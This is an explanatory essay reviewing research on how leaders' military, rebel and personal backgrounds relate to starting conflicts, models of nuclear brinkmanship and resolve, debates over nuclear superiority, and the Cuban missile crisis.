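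Horowitz and Stam had expected combat veterans to be more aggressive in autocracies. Where civilians control the armed forces, the soldiers who reach high office tend to be the less warlike ones, as when Americans elected Eisenhower president rather than MacArthur. Men who learned from combat that violence works have an advantage where soldiers take power by force.

The results are less clear for starting a war than for starting any dispute. Leaders who had served without seeing combat had about 1.9 times the odds of starting a war as leaders who had never served. For combat veterans, the odds depended on whether they had won their war. The estimates imply that those who had won had about 1.6 times the odds of leaders who had never served, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that combat teaches caution. Wars are rare, so all these figures are uncertain.

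### Is this an attitude to risk?

Rebellions usually fail, and the losers often go to prison or die. Horowitz and Stam therefore think that people who lead rebellions are probably more willing to take risks than most. If so, a rebel past would help predict which leaders will take risks, whether rebellion changed them or just attracted people who already liked danger.

A 2015 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that former rebels were also more likely to seek nuclear weapons. A leader who starts a secret nuclear program risks sanctions or an attack. But a former rebel may also value his country's independence highly and see the bomb as insurance against invasion, in which case he might want one even if he is risk-averse.

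Combat veterans are even harder to classify. Horowitz and Stam cite a survey of retired American officers in which those who had seen combat were less sensitive to risk than the others, but approved of force in fewer situations. Research in Burundi also found that people in villages exposed to fighting were more willing to take risks. Combat may make people more willing to take risks in general but more reluctant to start a war. O'Neill warns about inferring attitudes from actions, and a count of disputes measures willingness to use force, which could come from a belief that force works rather than from an attitude to risk.

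### Turning a life into a score

*Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, combines many facts about leaders' backgrounds into a single risk index. The index estimates how likely each leader is to start a dispute, based on how often leaders with similar backgrounds did so. The weakness of such a method is that it weights each fact using the same disputes that researchers want to explain.

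Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders’ Willingness to Use Force*, wanted a measure that did not depend on leaders' conflict records. They borrowed a method from educational testing. An examiner cannot observe ability directly but can infer it from which questions a student gets right. In the same way, the model treats willingness to use force as a hidden quantity and each background fact as a test question:

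Pr(leader has the trait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(θ − α)))

Here θ is the leader's willingness to use force, α is the value of θ at which a leader has a 50 percent chance of having the trait, and β is how sharply the trait separates hawks from doves. For military service, α is 0.94 and β is almost 1. Scores in the first version of the measure run from about −0.7 to 2, so under the model the least warlike leader has a 17 percent chance of having served and the most warlike a 74 percent chance.

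The first version uses 11 facts about military service, rebellion and whether the leader took power irregularly, for example in a coup. The β values are all close to 1, so a leader's score depends mostly on how many of the 11 facts apply. Carter and Smith set the direction of the scale by placing Hitler at the warlike end and the Dalai Lama at the other, so Hitler's high score is not evidence that the measure works.

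Military service counts towards a higher score, with or without combat. John F. Kennedy served, saw combat and was on the winning side, which gives him three of the 11 facts, while George W. Bush has two. The first version should therefore rate Kennedy as more willing to use force than Bush. But Horowitz and Stam's overall estimates give a leader with Bush's background an 18 percent chance of starting a dispute each year, and one with Kennedy's about 13 percent. Bush did start two wars, but the first followed the attacks of September 2001, and comparing two presidents can't show which measure is better.

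A second version adds political ideology and psychological traits. *Add Estimates of Leader Willingness to Use Force to Leader-Year Data*, a guide to research software, recommends this version because it performed best in Carter and Smith's tests. But Carter and Smith had ideology scores for only 1,199 of their 2,965 leaders, and a psychological index, which another researcher derived from leaders' own words, for just 42. For most leaders, the second score therefore adds little to the first.

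Two further versions use 36 facts, including marriages and former jobs. Being a lawyer or an orphan could make a leader more or less warlike, so Carter and Smith coded each trait according to how it correlated with starting disputes. Never having been an orphan therefore counts as a sign of willingness to use force. This coding makes the two versions depend on conflict records, which Carter and Smith had set out to avoid, but it does not affect the first two versions.

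Measures based on a leader's speech could in principle capture personality better than a list of past jobs. But researchers need enough unscripted speech to analyze, and leaders who want rivals to think they are bold have a reason to choose their words carefully even in unscripted remarks.

### Do dangerous times choose the leader?

Suppose a country's neighbor is arming, its voters respond by electing a former soldier, and a war follows. The war might have happened under any leader, but a study that compared former soldiers with other leaders would wrongly attribute it to the leader's background.

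Horowitz and Stam give several reasons to doubt that their results arise because countries choose leaders with military or rebel backgrounds when they expect conflict. Most leaders did their military service decades before taking office, when the dangers facing their country were often different. Voters usually care more about the economy, and a country cannot always replace its leader when a threat appears. If countries changed leaders just before disputes, new leaders would start more of them, but time in office made no difference. The results also held after adjusting for whether another state had challenged the country in the past five years. A recent challenge raised the odds of starting a dispute by about as much as having a former rebel as leader.

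Horowitz and Stam argue that worried voters would choose combat veterans, who would then appear more warlike than they are. This is a good defense of the finding that combat has little effect overall, but it does not help with rebels, who often come to power during upheaval. The effect of having been a rebel remained after Horowitz and Stam adjusted for recent civil war, revolutionary government and irregular entry into office, but these adjustments cannot account for dangers that no one has measured.

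A better comparison would use leaders who took office at random. Horowitz and Stam report that their results hold for the leaders whose entry into office was closest to random, following an approach that economists had used to study how economic growth changes when a leader dies in office.

Very close elections are also almost a random choice between candidates. When a candidate wins by a handful of votes, the country's neighbors, economy and army would have been the same had the other candidate won. Researchers can therefore compare countries where one type of candidate barely won with countries where that type barely lost. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2019) did this for presidential elections in *Is There a War Party?* They found that electing right-wing candidates made states more aggressive, and that electing candidates from a challenger party made states much more likely to start disputes,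 especially in the first year.

In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (2005), Horowitz, McDermott and Stam examined more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes, including in democracies. In personalist regimes, where one person dominates the government, the relationship reversed. Horowitz and Stam later estimated that a leader 20 years older had about 25 percent higher odds of starting a dispute, though the evidence for this was weak.

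In 2024, the researchers who had studied parties looked at close elections between candidates at least ten years apart in age. Contrary to the earlier finding, countries were much less likely to enter military conflicts after narrowly electing the older candidate, according to *Seeing Like a District* (Bertoli and Hazlett 2025). Countries with older leaders may differ in other ways that make them fight more, which could explain the conflicting results. The close-election result deserves more weight on what happens when a democracy picks the older of two candidates, because it compares countries in similar positions.

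Even so, it does not show that age itself makes leaders peaceful. Bertoli and Hazlett explain that a close election identifies the effect of electing a type of person, including whatever else tends to come with that type. Older candidates may have more experience in government, or belong more often to the party already in power. Comparing close elections makes the countries alike but does not remove these differences between candidates. They found that 17 of 28 recent articles in leading journals were inconsistent about the distinction between the effect of electing a type of person and the effect of the trait itself.

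If voters are biased against women, a woman has to be more competent than her opponent to reach a near tie, so comparing narrow winners would mix the effect of sex with that of competence. Bertoli and Hazlett reply that voters and foreign governments usually want to know how the actual candidates would behave, so the combined effect is the right one for them. That effect is less useful for explaining why some people take more risks than others. The method also leaves out dictators and landslide winners.

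### Queens and women in crises

Only about 40 of the leaders in Carter and Smith's data, or 1.4 percent, are women, so modern records provide little evidence about how a leader's sex relates to war. Hereditary monarchies offer another way to study the question. In a 2020 study, the economist Oeindrila Dube and the political scientist S. P. Harish examined European monarchs from the fifteenth century to the early twentieth. A queen was less likely to inherit if the previous monarch's first child was a boy, and more likely if the previous monarch had a sister. Since nobody could choose a baby's sex, Dube and Harish used these accidents of birth to separate the effect of having a queen from the effects of the conditions that might have brought one to power.

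Dube and Harish found that states took part in more wars under queens than under kings. Unmarried queens were attacked more often than unmarried kings, and married queens attacked more often than married kings. They suggest that married queens could use their husbands to help govern and secure allies, while kings rarely shared work with their wives in the same way.

The study is good evidence against the idea that female rulers are always more peaceful. But it cannot show whether queens liked risk more than kings did, because queens' wars depended on how other rulers treated them and how much help they had at home. A risk-averse queen may have found more wars worth fighting if she had a capable husband and a strong ally.

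Experiments on modern crisis bargaining also suggest that other people's reactions matter. In survey experiments using hypothetical crises, Joshua Schwartz and Christopher Blair found that the public punished female leaders, and male leaders facing a female opponent, more politically for backing down from a threat than it punished men facing other men. This could make a woman's threats more believable, because she has more to lose by retreating, but it also makes it harder for her to leave a crisis. Like fear of losing office, this pressure could lead a leader to take a risk whatever her temperament.

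### Advisers, institutions and unchecked leaders

A leader's personality can affect a country's decisions only as far as other people allow. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ* argues that hawks and doves should behave most differently when their jobs are safe, because political security may free a hawk to start a conflict but will not lead a pacifist to start one. If that is right, hawks may account for most of the additional crises that Chiozza and Goemans found among secure leaders.

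McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, is most worried about personalist leaders with nuclear weapons. Such leaders don't have to persuade a parliament or a cabinet, and they choose advisers for loyalty instead of competence. She thinks they are therefore more exposed to four common biases:

- Overconfidence is being surer of one's judgments than their accuracy justifies.
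- The planning fallacy is expecting one's own projects to take less time and cost less than similar ones did.
- The illusion of validity is trusting a prediction because the story behind it hangs together.
- The prominence effect is letting one value that is easy to defend, usually national security, outweigh all others, however much harm results.

Everyone has these biases to some extent, but most people meet others who correct them. McDermott adds that dictators may have gained power partly through exaggerated confidence, so their careers seem to confirm that they should trust their instincts. She gives the example of Putin, who she says expected to win in Ukraine in three days. She also cites an experiment with simulated wars in which the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. The tendency was stronger among men.

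Her article draws on existing research rather than new data on leaders, so it does not show how much more biased dictators are than presidents. Horowitz and Stam's results give her argument some indirect support, since military background made much more difference in extreme autocracies. But a rebel past had no larger effect there, which would be odd if autocracy simply gave every personal trait more influence. Age also had a different effect in personalist regimes, possibly because dictators who reach old age have had to avoid disastrous gambles.

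Of the four biases, only the prominence effect mainly concerns what a leader values. The other three distort his view of what will happen, so they could lead even a risk-averse dictator to attack. Better information might stop him, while a leader who likes gambling might go ahead even if he knew the odds. McDermott suggests, among other remedies, asking leaders why they might be wrong and having them complete a checklist before any nuclear launch. She admits that the leaders who most need such procedures are the least likely to adopt them.

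### How much do these traits explain?

A trait can raise the chance of a dispute by half and still explain very little of the variation between leaders. Horowitz and Stam's estimates imply that a country would start a dispute in about 12 of 100 years under leaders who had never served in the military, and in about 18 of 100 under leaders who had served without combat. Two-thirds of the disputes in the second group would probably have happened anyway, and the country would start none in the other 82 years.

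A linear model that included national power, type of government, recent disputes and leaders' backgrounds accounted for 19 percent of the variation in whether a state started a dispute in a given year. Horowitz and Stam do not report how much of this came from leaders' backgrounds. A rough calculation suggests that a rebel past and military service without combat together account for about 1 percent of the total variation, assuming each raises the chance of starting a dispute by six percentage points and is as common as in the LEAD dataset.

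That figure is low partly because a leader's biography is only a crude guide to what he is like. It covers just two facts about his past, so it does not mean that leaders themselves account for only 1 percent. The close elections suggest that replacing one leader with another can greatly change the risk of conflict, even when nobody can tell which of the leader's qualities was responsible. A government that knows only that its rival's president was once a rebel should slightly raise its estimate of the danger. It would learn more from what he has done in office and who can stop him.

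## Does the side that accepts more risk win a nuclear crisis?

A leader who likes taking risks can start an ordinary war and hope to win it, but he cannot hope to win against an enemy that could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy his country. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. When two rivals both have it, neither can credibly threaten all-out war, because carrying out the threat would be suicide. But they still disagree about territory and allies, and sometimes one backs down. The American economist Thomas Schelling tried to explain why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966).

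Schelling imagined two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But one of them can step closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel, where he might slip, and the other may give in out of fear. Governments can create a similar risk by putting their forces on alert, fighting a small war, or letting their pilots fly dangerously close to the other side's aircraft. Each step raises the chance that events will get out of control. A leader who would never choose a nuclear war may still accept a small chance of one, so the other side can believe the threat. Schelling called these "threats that leave something to chance", and brinkmanship consists mainly of making them.

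### The greatest risk worth running

Suppose a leader values winning the crisis at W, yielding at Y and nuclear disaster at D. If he were sure to win by running a risk r of disaster, holding on would be worth (1 − r)W + rD. This is at least as good as yielding if

r ≤ (W − Y) / (W − D)

In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) defines a state's resolve as the largest risk it would run to prevail.

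| Winning | Yielding | Disaster | Greatest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | −9 | 18% |
| 1 | −1 | −9 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | −99 | 1% |

A state's resolve rises if victory becomes more valuable or yielding becomes more humiliating, and falls if the potential disaster becomes worse. One side can therefore have an advantage even when both have large nuclear arsenals, because the side that cares more about the dispute is willing to run more risk.

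Resolve differs from attitude to risk. A leader with a resolve of 10 percent would accept a gamble between victory and disaster only if the chance of victory were at least 90 percent. As with O'Neill's thresholds, he may demand such good odds because he dislikes gambling or because he has little to gain.

To separate a leader's attitude to risk from how much he cares about the dispute, suppose these outcomes could be measured on a scale with equal steps, and yielding lay nine-tenths of the way from disaster to victory. A risk-neutral leader would then accept up to a 10 percent risk of disaster. A leader with square-root utility would accept only about 5 percent, and one with squared utility 19 percent. The leader with squared utility would behave almost exactly like a risk-neutral leader for whom winning rather than yielding was worth twice as much, so his rival could not tell from the risks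 he took whether he liked gambling or cared deeply about the dispute. The difference wouldn't matter in this crisis, but it would matter in predicting the next one, because a taste for gambling would carry over to a dispute about something else, while a strong interest in one island would not.

### Bidding in risk

Powell argues that there is no crisis if both governments know which of them has more resolve. The less resolute one knows that its rival would outlast it, so it is better off yielding now than running some risk and yielding later.

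Crises therefore happen only when the balance of resolve is unclear. Powell treats them as a kind of auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The danger grows as long as the crisis lasts, and each side decides how far to let it grow. If A will hold on until the total risk of disaster reaches 3 percent and B until it reaches 5 percent, A quits at 3 percent and B wins, unless disaster happens first. Both sides run a 3 percent risk, which is the loser's bid.

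In this model, the side that accepts more risk wins by assumption. It is harder to explain what makes a government accept more, because the risk it accepts is usually far below its resolve, the most it would risk for a guaranteed victory. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because holding on a little longer is certain to add danger but only makes victory somewhat more likely.

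A government's bid also depends on what each side believes about the other. The government holds out longer if its rival thinks it is tough and gives up sooner if it thinks its rival is tough, so the more resolute side can lose.

For example, suppose A values victory at 1, yielding at 0 and disaster at −4, which gives it a resolve of 20 percent. B's resolve is only 10 percent, and B intends to quit when the risk reaches 2 percent. A doesn't know this and suspects that B would hold out past 20 percent. If A waits until the risk reaches 2 percent and B quits, the crisis is worth 0.90 to A on average. If B does not quit and A yields, it is worth −0.08. Waiting makes sense only if A thinks the chance that B will quit is above about 8 percent. If A puts that chance at 5 percent, it yields at once, even though B has half its resolve.

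In Powell's model, the risk of disaster is also highest when A is unsure whether B is weak or strong, and each side has some reason to think it will win. If A is confident either way, one side soon backs down. The political scientist Richard Betts makes a similar point about the Cold War. He thinks it looks safe mainly because people remember its second half, after crises over Berlin and Cuba had shown each side what the other would tolerate.

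Betts described Schelling's strategy as maximizing risk, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg took it to mean that statesmen would be eager to run risks. Powell replies that nobody in the model wants any risk. Each side holds out because yielding looks slightly worse than another small increase in danger. Evidence that leaders were frightened and hesitant therefore doesn't count against brinkmanship.

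### Military strength and nuclear risk

In the auction, having the stronger army makes no difference. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, thought this was unrealistic, because leaders in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off between power and safety. Sending more troops improves a government's position on the ground but makes the fighting more likely to get out of hand. In the revised model, the more likely the defender is to have greater resolve, the less force the challenger uses.

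The revised model also gives a precise form to an old idea, the stability-instability paradox. If the nuclear danger rises quickly as states use more force, serious fighting becomes less likely but small conflicts become more likely.

The political scientist Peter Schram thinks this explains the limited war that India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, but not cases in which nuclear powers used overwhelming force. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) assumes that nuclear danger depends mainly on how long a war lasts, because a longer war allows more opportunities for a false alarm, a misread map, or an attack on the enemy's communications that makes its leaders fear for their nuclear forces. Wars between evenly matched armies last longest.

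In his model, a defender first decides how strong an army to build. A challenger then decides whether to try to take something from the defender, and the defender either fights or gives it up. If the defender has a chance p of winning a war that stays conventional, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α / [p(1 − p)])

where n is the rate at which such wars turn nuclear and α sets how quickly they end in other ways. The table uses values of 0.2 and 1, with time in years.

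| Stronger side's chance of winning | Average length of war | Chance of a nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 months | 4.8% |
| 75% | 2.2 months | 3.6% |
| 90% | 1.1 months | 1.8% |

Schram shows that nuclear danger can lead governments to spend more on their armies, even though it makes the challenger more reluctant to fight, because it makes the defender more reluctant too. Suppose a territory is worth 1 to the challenger, while a nuclear exchange is worth −10 and each year of fighting −2 to each side. To deter the challenger, the defender needs an army strong enough that the challenger expects war to leave it worse off, and the defender must be willing to use that army.

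| Value of the territory to the defender | Chance of winning it needs without nuclear risk | With nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% |

A defender that values the territory at 4 would fight even with a weak army, so the nuclear danger only adds to the challenger's fear. A defender that values it at 1 would rather give up the territory than risk a long war, and the challenger knows this. That defender needs a bigger army than it would in a world without nuclear weapons. Schram uses this result to explain why President Eisenhower found it hard to replace expensive conventional forces with nuclear weapons. The result could also help explain why the West relied on nuclear risk to defend West Germany but avoided it in Vietnam.

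In the model, a government may use more force to reduce nuclear risk. Schram applies this to Hungary in 1956, when the Soviet Union crushed an uprising quickly and brutally although Western countries might have intervened. A short operation left them less time to do so. But a government that gave no thought to nuclear war would also have wanted to end a revolt quickly, so Hungary is only weak evidence for the theory. The result also depends on the main danger coming from how long the fighting lasts. Schram leaves open the possibility that a massive opening attack would frighten the other side into escalating, in which case using more force to finish quickly would increase the nuclear risk.

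Schram's model is more encouraging than Powell's. In Schram's model, conflicts are fewer and nuclear risk is lower when governments can signal resolve by building up conventional forces than when they signal it by raising the nuclear danger directly.

### Does a larger arsenal win crises?

Anything that makes a nuclear war less terrible for one side raises its resolve. If a missile defense halved the harm in the first row of the resolve table, from −9 to −4.5, the greatest risk worth running would rise from 10 to 18 percent. Powell concluded that an American missile defense would make a small nuclear state somewhat more likely to back down. But unless the defense was extremely good, it would also make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely, because the American government would press its interests harder. For example, if a defense stopped half of all attacks but led the government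 to run three times the risk, the country would be in more danger than before.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig applied the same reasoning to the size of arsenals. A state with more weapons than its rival might destroy some of the rival's weapons before they were launched, or at least expect to suffer less in a nuclear war. It should therefore be willing to run more risk and win more crises. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Kroenig tested this on 20 crises between nuclear powers from 1946 to 2001 and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win.

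Kroenig's data contain 52 observations but far fewer independent cases, because each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side. If the United States defeats the Soviet Union in a crisis, the Soviet defeat adds no new information. That leaves 26 pairs, and several of those come from the same crisis.

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reanalyzed the data in a draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority*, and found that a faulty variable had sorted the observations into 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting it made the standard error 43 percent larger and raised the p-value, which is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if superiority had no effect, from 0.003 to 0.039. Using a method better suited to small samples then raised it to 0.072, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

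The critics also questioned several of the cases. The data included France in the 1961 Berlin crisis but listed its arsenal as zero. They listed Israel as a nuclear power facing the Soviet Union in the 1967 Six-Day War, when American intelligence thought there were no nuclear weapons in the area. They also listed India as superior to Pakistan in 1999 and 2001, although estimates of the two arsenals overlapped. Dropping a single crisis, such as the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, was enough to make the link statistically insignificant even with the less demanding correction.

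Higgins and colleagues found a more reliable link between winning and having a secure second strike. They advise against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, which applies to their own finding as well as Kroenig's. Twenty-six pairs are too few to tell whether nuclear superiority helps, so a p-value of 0.072 does not show that it is useless.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used a larger set of cases to study a different question, whether nuclear weapons help states make compellent threats, which are meant to make another state change its behavior. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) compares states with and without nuclear weapons across more than 200 such threats from 1918 to 2001, and concludes that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools for this purpose. *Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality*, the last chapter of their 2017 book, attributes this to a lack of credibility,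 since hardly anyone believes that a government would launch a nuclear attack to win a political dispute. Schelling started from the same problem but thought brinkmanship offered a way around it.

Success rates may be a poor measure of bargaining strength, because stronger states may demand more. An article on the Duck of Minerva blog gives the example of strong states that demand 90 percent of what is in dispute and weak states that demand 30 percent. If both groups succeed half the time, a researcher will find no link between strength and success, even though the strong states demand three times as much. The risk-neutral version of Fearon's model predicts this pattern. Nuclear weapons could therefore be useful in bargaining without making threats succeed more often.

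Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) that both sides of the dispute have neglected another problem, which is how states get into these crises. A government that can see it is weaker or cares less will usually avoid a crisis if it can. The crises that do occur will therefore mostly be between well-matched opponents. Nobody could have predicted the outcomes of these crises beforehand, and they depend on the signals the opponents send during the crisis. Powell's auction also implies that when superiority is obvious and decisive, the inferior side gives way before a crisis starts, so researchers have no case to record.

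It is also hard to test whether the more resolute side wins a nuclear crisis. Resolve can't be observed directly, and historians often judge it by who backed down. An independent measure would have to be based on what each government had at stake before the crisis began, but governments tend to avoid crises in which the stakes clearly favor one side.

A few detailed cases may be more informative than a regression. Advocates of nuclear superiority often cite the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and Kargil. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) reviews declassified records of all four and argues that advocates have neglected the evidence or read it selectively. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald suggest in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that no single answer may exist, because nuclear crises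 don't all work the same way. If superiority matters in some crises but not others, a study's result will depend on which cases it includes and how it classifies them.

### Who makes the final choice?

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott object to Schelling's comparison of a nuclear crisis to a mountaineer who falls when the gravel gives way, because a person usually still has to decide to launch the weapons. If leaders are rational and in control, they will stop short of destroying themselves whatever accidents happen, so it is unclear why a rival should be afraid. Theorists have usually avoided this problem by treating escalation as something that just happens after an accident or a false alarm. Pauly and McDermott think the risk comes largely from the people who respond to these events.

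They identify three sources of this risk. The first is accidents, such as a collision between aircraft. An accident can make a crisis much worse, but leaders can choose to ignore it. The second is a leader's limited self-control. He may panic, want revenge for a humiliation, or act on a mistaken belief that an attack is coming. The third is his limited control over other people. An officer with authority to fire may use it, and in a limited war the enemy also decides whether to escalate.

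The risk of nuclear war in a crisis can depend heavily on the person in charge. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone shoots down an aircraft. If the leader whose aircraft was lost has a 5 percent chance of responding in a way that leads to nuclear war, the overall risk is 1 percent. If anger raises that chance to 25 percent, the overall risk is 5 percent. The two crises might look identical from outside, with the same forces on the same level of alert. A rival who is unsure which kind of leader he faces has good reason to be afraid, and in Pauly and McDermott's account, this fear gives brinkmanship its force.

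Leaders may also misjudge the danger. They tend to overestimate their control over events and to see the other side as more united than it is. A leader who knows that his own generals sometimes act without orders may still assume that the other side's government ordered a shot fired by its forces.

Pauly and McDermott object to Powell's assumption that danger rises by itself as a crisis continues, because leaders often create it on purpose. They compare Kroenig's superior state to a mountaineer who tries to cut the rope tying him to his rival before pushing the rival off. If the rival sees the knife, he may act first. They also note that leaders sometimes take enormous risks knowingly. In 1941, Tojo told Konoe that a man sometimes had to close his eyes and jump from the hillside veranda of Kiyomizu Temple in Kyoto.

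Their theory explains persuasively where the danger comes from, but it is hard to use for prediction. It implies that a more emotional leader makes a crisis riskier, but he might either frighten his rival into yielding or provoke him into war. Nobody has measured how often leaders lose control of themselves in nuclear crises, and no such crisis has ended in nuclear war.

### Has a great war ever begun by accident?

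Schelling's theory depends on a real possibility that war could start without anyone deciding to start it. The usual historical example is July 1914, but in an article published at the end of the Cold War, Trachtenberg argued that there was remarkably little evidence for the popular view that mobilization timetables pulled statesmen into a war they did not want. In his reading, Germany's chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, stopped trying to prevent the war after weeks of strain and let it happen, rather than losing control of events.

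The political scientist Jacques Hymans draws attention to Trachtenberg's account of 1914 in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Pauly and McDermott's article. He notes that other scholars dispute the account, but thinks it supports Pauly and McDermott's view that individuals remain responsible for what happens in a crisis. Trachtenberg also worried about the political effects of the older view, because a leader who expects to blame impersonal forces may be less careful.

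His account of 1914 does not rule out accidental nuclear war. A leader warned of incoming missiles may have minutes to respond, whereas a general in 1914 had days to mobilize an army. Later research on command systems and near accidents has given Schelling's idea some of the empirical support it originally lacked. These studies show how a war could start by accident, but not how likely that is.

In the same discussion, Joshua Rovner suggests that threats that leave something to chance may be too vague to win concessions and less dangerous than people fear. Janice Gross Stein observes that when Russia hinted at using nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the United States warned that it would respond to a nuclear attack with severe conventional force, and neither gave in nor made nuclear threats of its own. This is close to the opposite of Schelling's advice, because the United States told its opponent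 what would happen. Pauly and McDermott concede that restraint seems to have brought some stability, but add that luck may have helped more than anyone would like to admit.

Brinkmanship could work even if the real danger were small, as long as leaders believed the danger was real. Despite his doubts about 1914, Trachtenberg concluded that senior American officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could begin without either side deciding to start it.

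## How did Cold War leaders weigh a small chance of nuclear war?

Governments seldom record how likely they think a war is, so historians usually have to infer it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best case to study because President Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings, and a Soviet official, Vladimir Malin, took notes when Khrushchev met his colleagues. The Cold War International History Project has published Malin's notes in translation, along with the explanation Khrushchev gave the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October, two days after agreeing to withdraw his missiles.

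### Why Khrushchev sent the missiles

In the spring of 1962, Khrushchev decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion of the island a year earlier and was running covert operations against its leader, Fidel Castro. The Soviets said they deployed the missiles because they feared another invasion. American files on the covert operations, which the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, helped to open in 1989, supported that claim. Radchenko and Zubok (2023), in *Blundering on the Brink*, add that Khrushchev resented American assertiveness in Europe. The United States had nuclear missiles in Turkey, and the Soviet Union had few that could reach America.

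The plan depended on secrecy. The commander of the Soviet missile forces, who knew little about missiles, told Khrushchev that Cuba's palm trees would hide them. Officers who surveyed the sites in July found that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. They told their superiors, but Khrushchev apparently never found out.

Radchenko and Zubok call the operation a poorly thought-out gamble that needed improbably good luck. Khrushchev may not have seen it as a gamble. If he believed the missiles would stay hidden until they were ready, his main mistake was misjudging the odds, and the decision is weak evidence of his taste for risk. Kennedy misjudged the odds too. According to a speaker at the JFK Library (2007), he had accepted his experts' view that such a deployment would be inconsistent with Soviet policy.

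On 22 October 1962, shortly before Kennedy announced on television that Soviet missiles had been found in Cuba, Khrushchev told his colleagues that he had wanted to intimidate the Americans, not to start a war. He said the tragedy was that the Americans might attack, Soviet forces would respond, and it could end in a big war. He had apparently given little thought to this danger when he approved the plan to send the missiles.

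### What Kennedy's advisers feared

Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October and debated how to respond with a small group of advisers for almost a week. They saw serious dangers in every option.

| Option | Main dangers the advisers saw |
|---|---|
| Protest but take no action | Khrushchev concludes that Kennedy is weak and moves against West Berlin |
| Blockade Cuba | The missiles already there become ready to fire, or ships clash at sea |
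| Bomb the missile sites | Some missiles survive, Soviet soldiers die, and Moscow retaliates in Turkey or Berlin |
| Invade Cuba | The same retaliation, and a ground war with Soviet troops |

The group used numbers mostly for military questions. According to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's notes of a 21 October meeting, the known missiles were probably no more than 60 percent of those on the island, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could promise to destroy at most 90 percent of the known ones. An air strike would therefore have missed nearly half of the missiles.

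During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers compared the risk of nuclear war under each option without estimating it in numbers. Kennedy said on 18 October that the question was which action "lessens the chances of a nuclear exchange". The next day he told the Joint Chiefs that if he attacked Cuba and the Soviet Union took Berlin, his only option would be to fire nuclear weapons. General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief, thought the Soviet Union would not respond to an attack on Cuba if the United States stood firm on Berlin. LeMay preferred bombing partly because he thought it less dangerous than Kennedy did, so their disagreement does not necessarily show that he was more willing to take risks.

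### "Between one in three and even"

In the best-known estimate of the danger, Kennedy put the odds of war "between one in three and even", but writers disagree about where the estimate comes from. Allison (2022) writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that Kennedy told his brother Robert this during the crisis, and takes it to mean nuclear war. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same range to historians looking back.

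The usual source for these odds is *Kennedy*, a 1965 biography by the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. According to Sorensen, Kennedy said afterwards that this was how likely he had thought the Soviet Union was to go all the way to war. The figure is secondhand and retrospective, and it does not specify nuclear war. Sorensen was also protective of the Kennedys. He edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days* (1969), and admitted 20 years later that he had removed an explicit account of the secret deal over Turkey.

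Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, gave a much lower figure in his 1988 book *Danger and Survival*. He thought the risk of nuclear escalation was small because both leaders were prudent and in control. He wrote that it might have been as high as one in 100, but that even a very small risk was too large for comfort.

The two estimates could both be right, since one is about war and the other about nuclear war. But if the chance of war was one in three, Bundy's figure implies only about a 3 percent chance that the war would turn nuclear. That seems far too low for a war fought on an island with many nuclear weapons. Bundy also knew that the crisis had ended peacefully, which may have made the danger look smaller.

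It is hard to believe that Kennedy knowingly chose to run a risk of nuclear war as high as his figure. By the formula for resolve, a leader would accept a one-in-three risk only if he thought that nuclear war, compared with victory, was at most three times as great a loss as backing down. At a risk of one in 100, the loss from war could be up to 100 times as great. Kennedy's concessions suggest that his view was much closer to the second. He may also have thought that backing down would only bring a more dangerous crisis over Berlin, so that no option was safe.

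Khrushchev gave no comparable figure for Cuba, although Russia Matters quotes him as saying that "we stood on the brink of war".

### Both leaders make concessions

Kennedy chose the blockade, which he announced on 22 October and called a quarantine. *The New York Review of Books* describes Khrushchev as chastened and confused by what followed, though nobody in the White House could be sure of this. On 25 October, Khrushchev told his colleagues that he was ready to remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. He made this offer in a private letter the next day.

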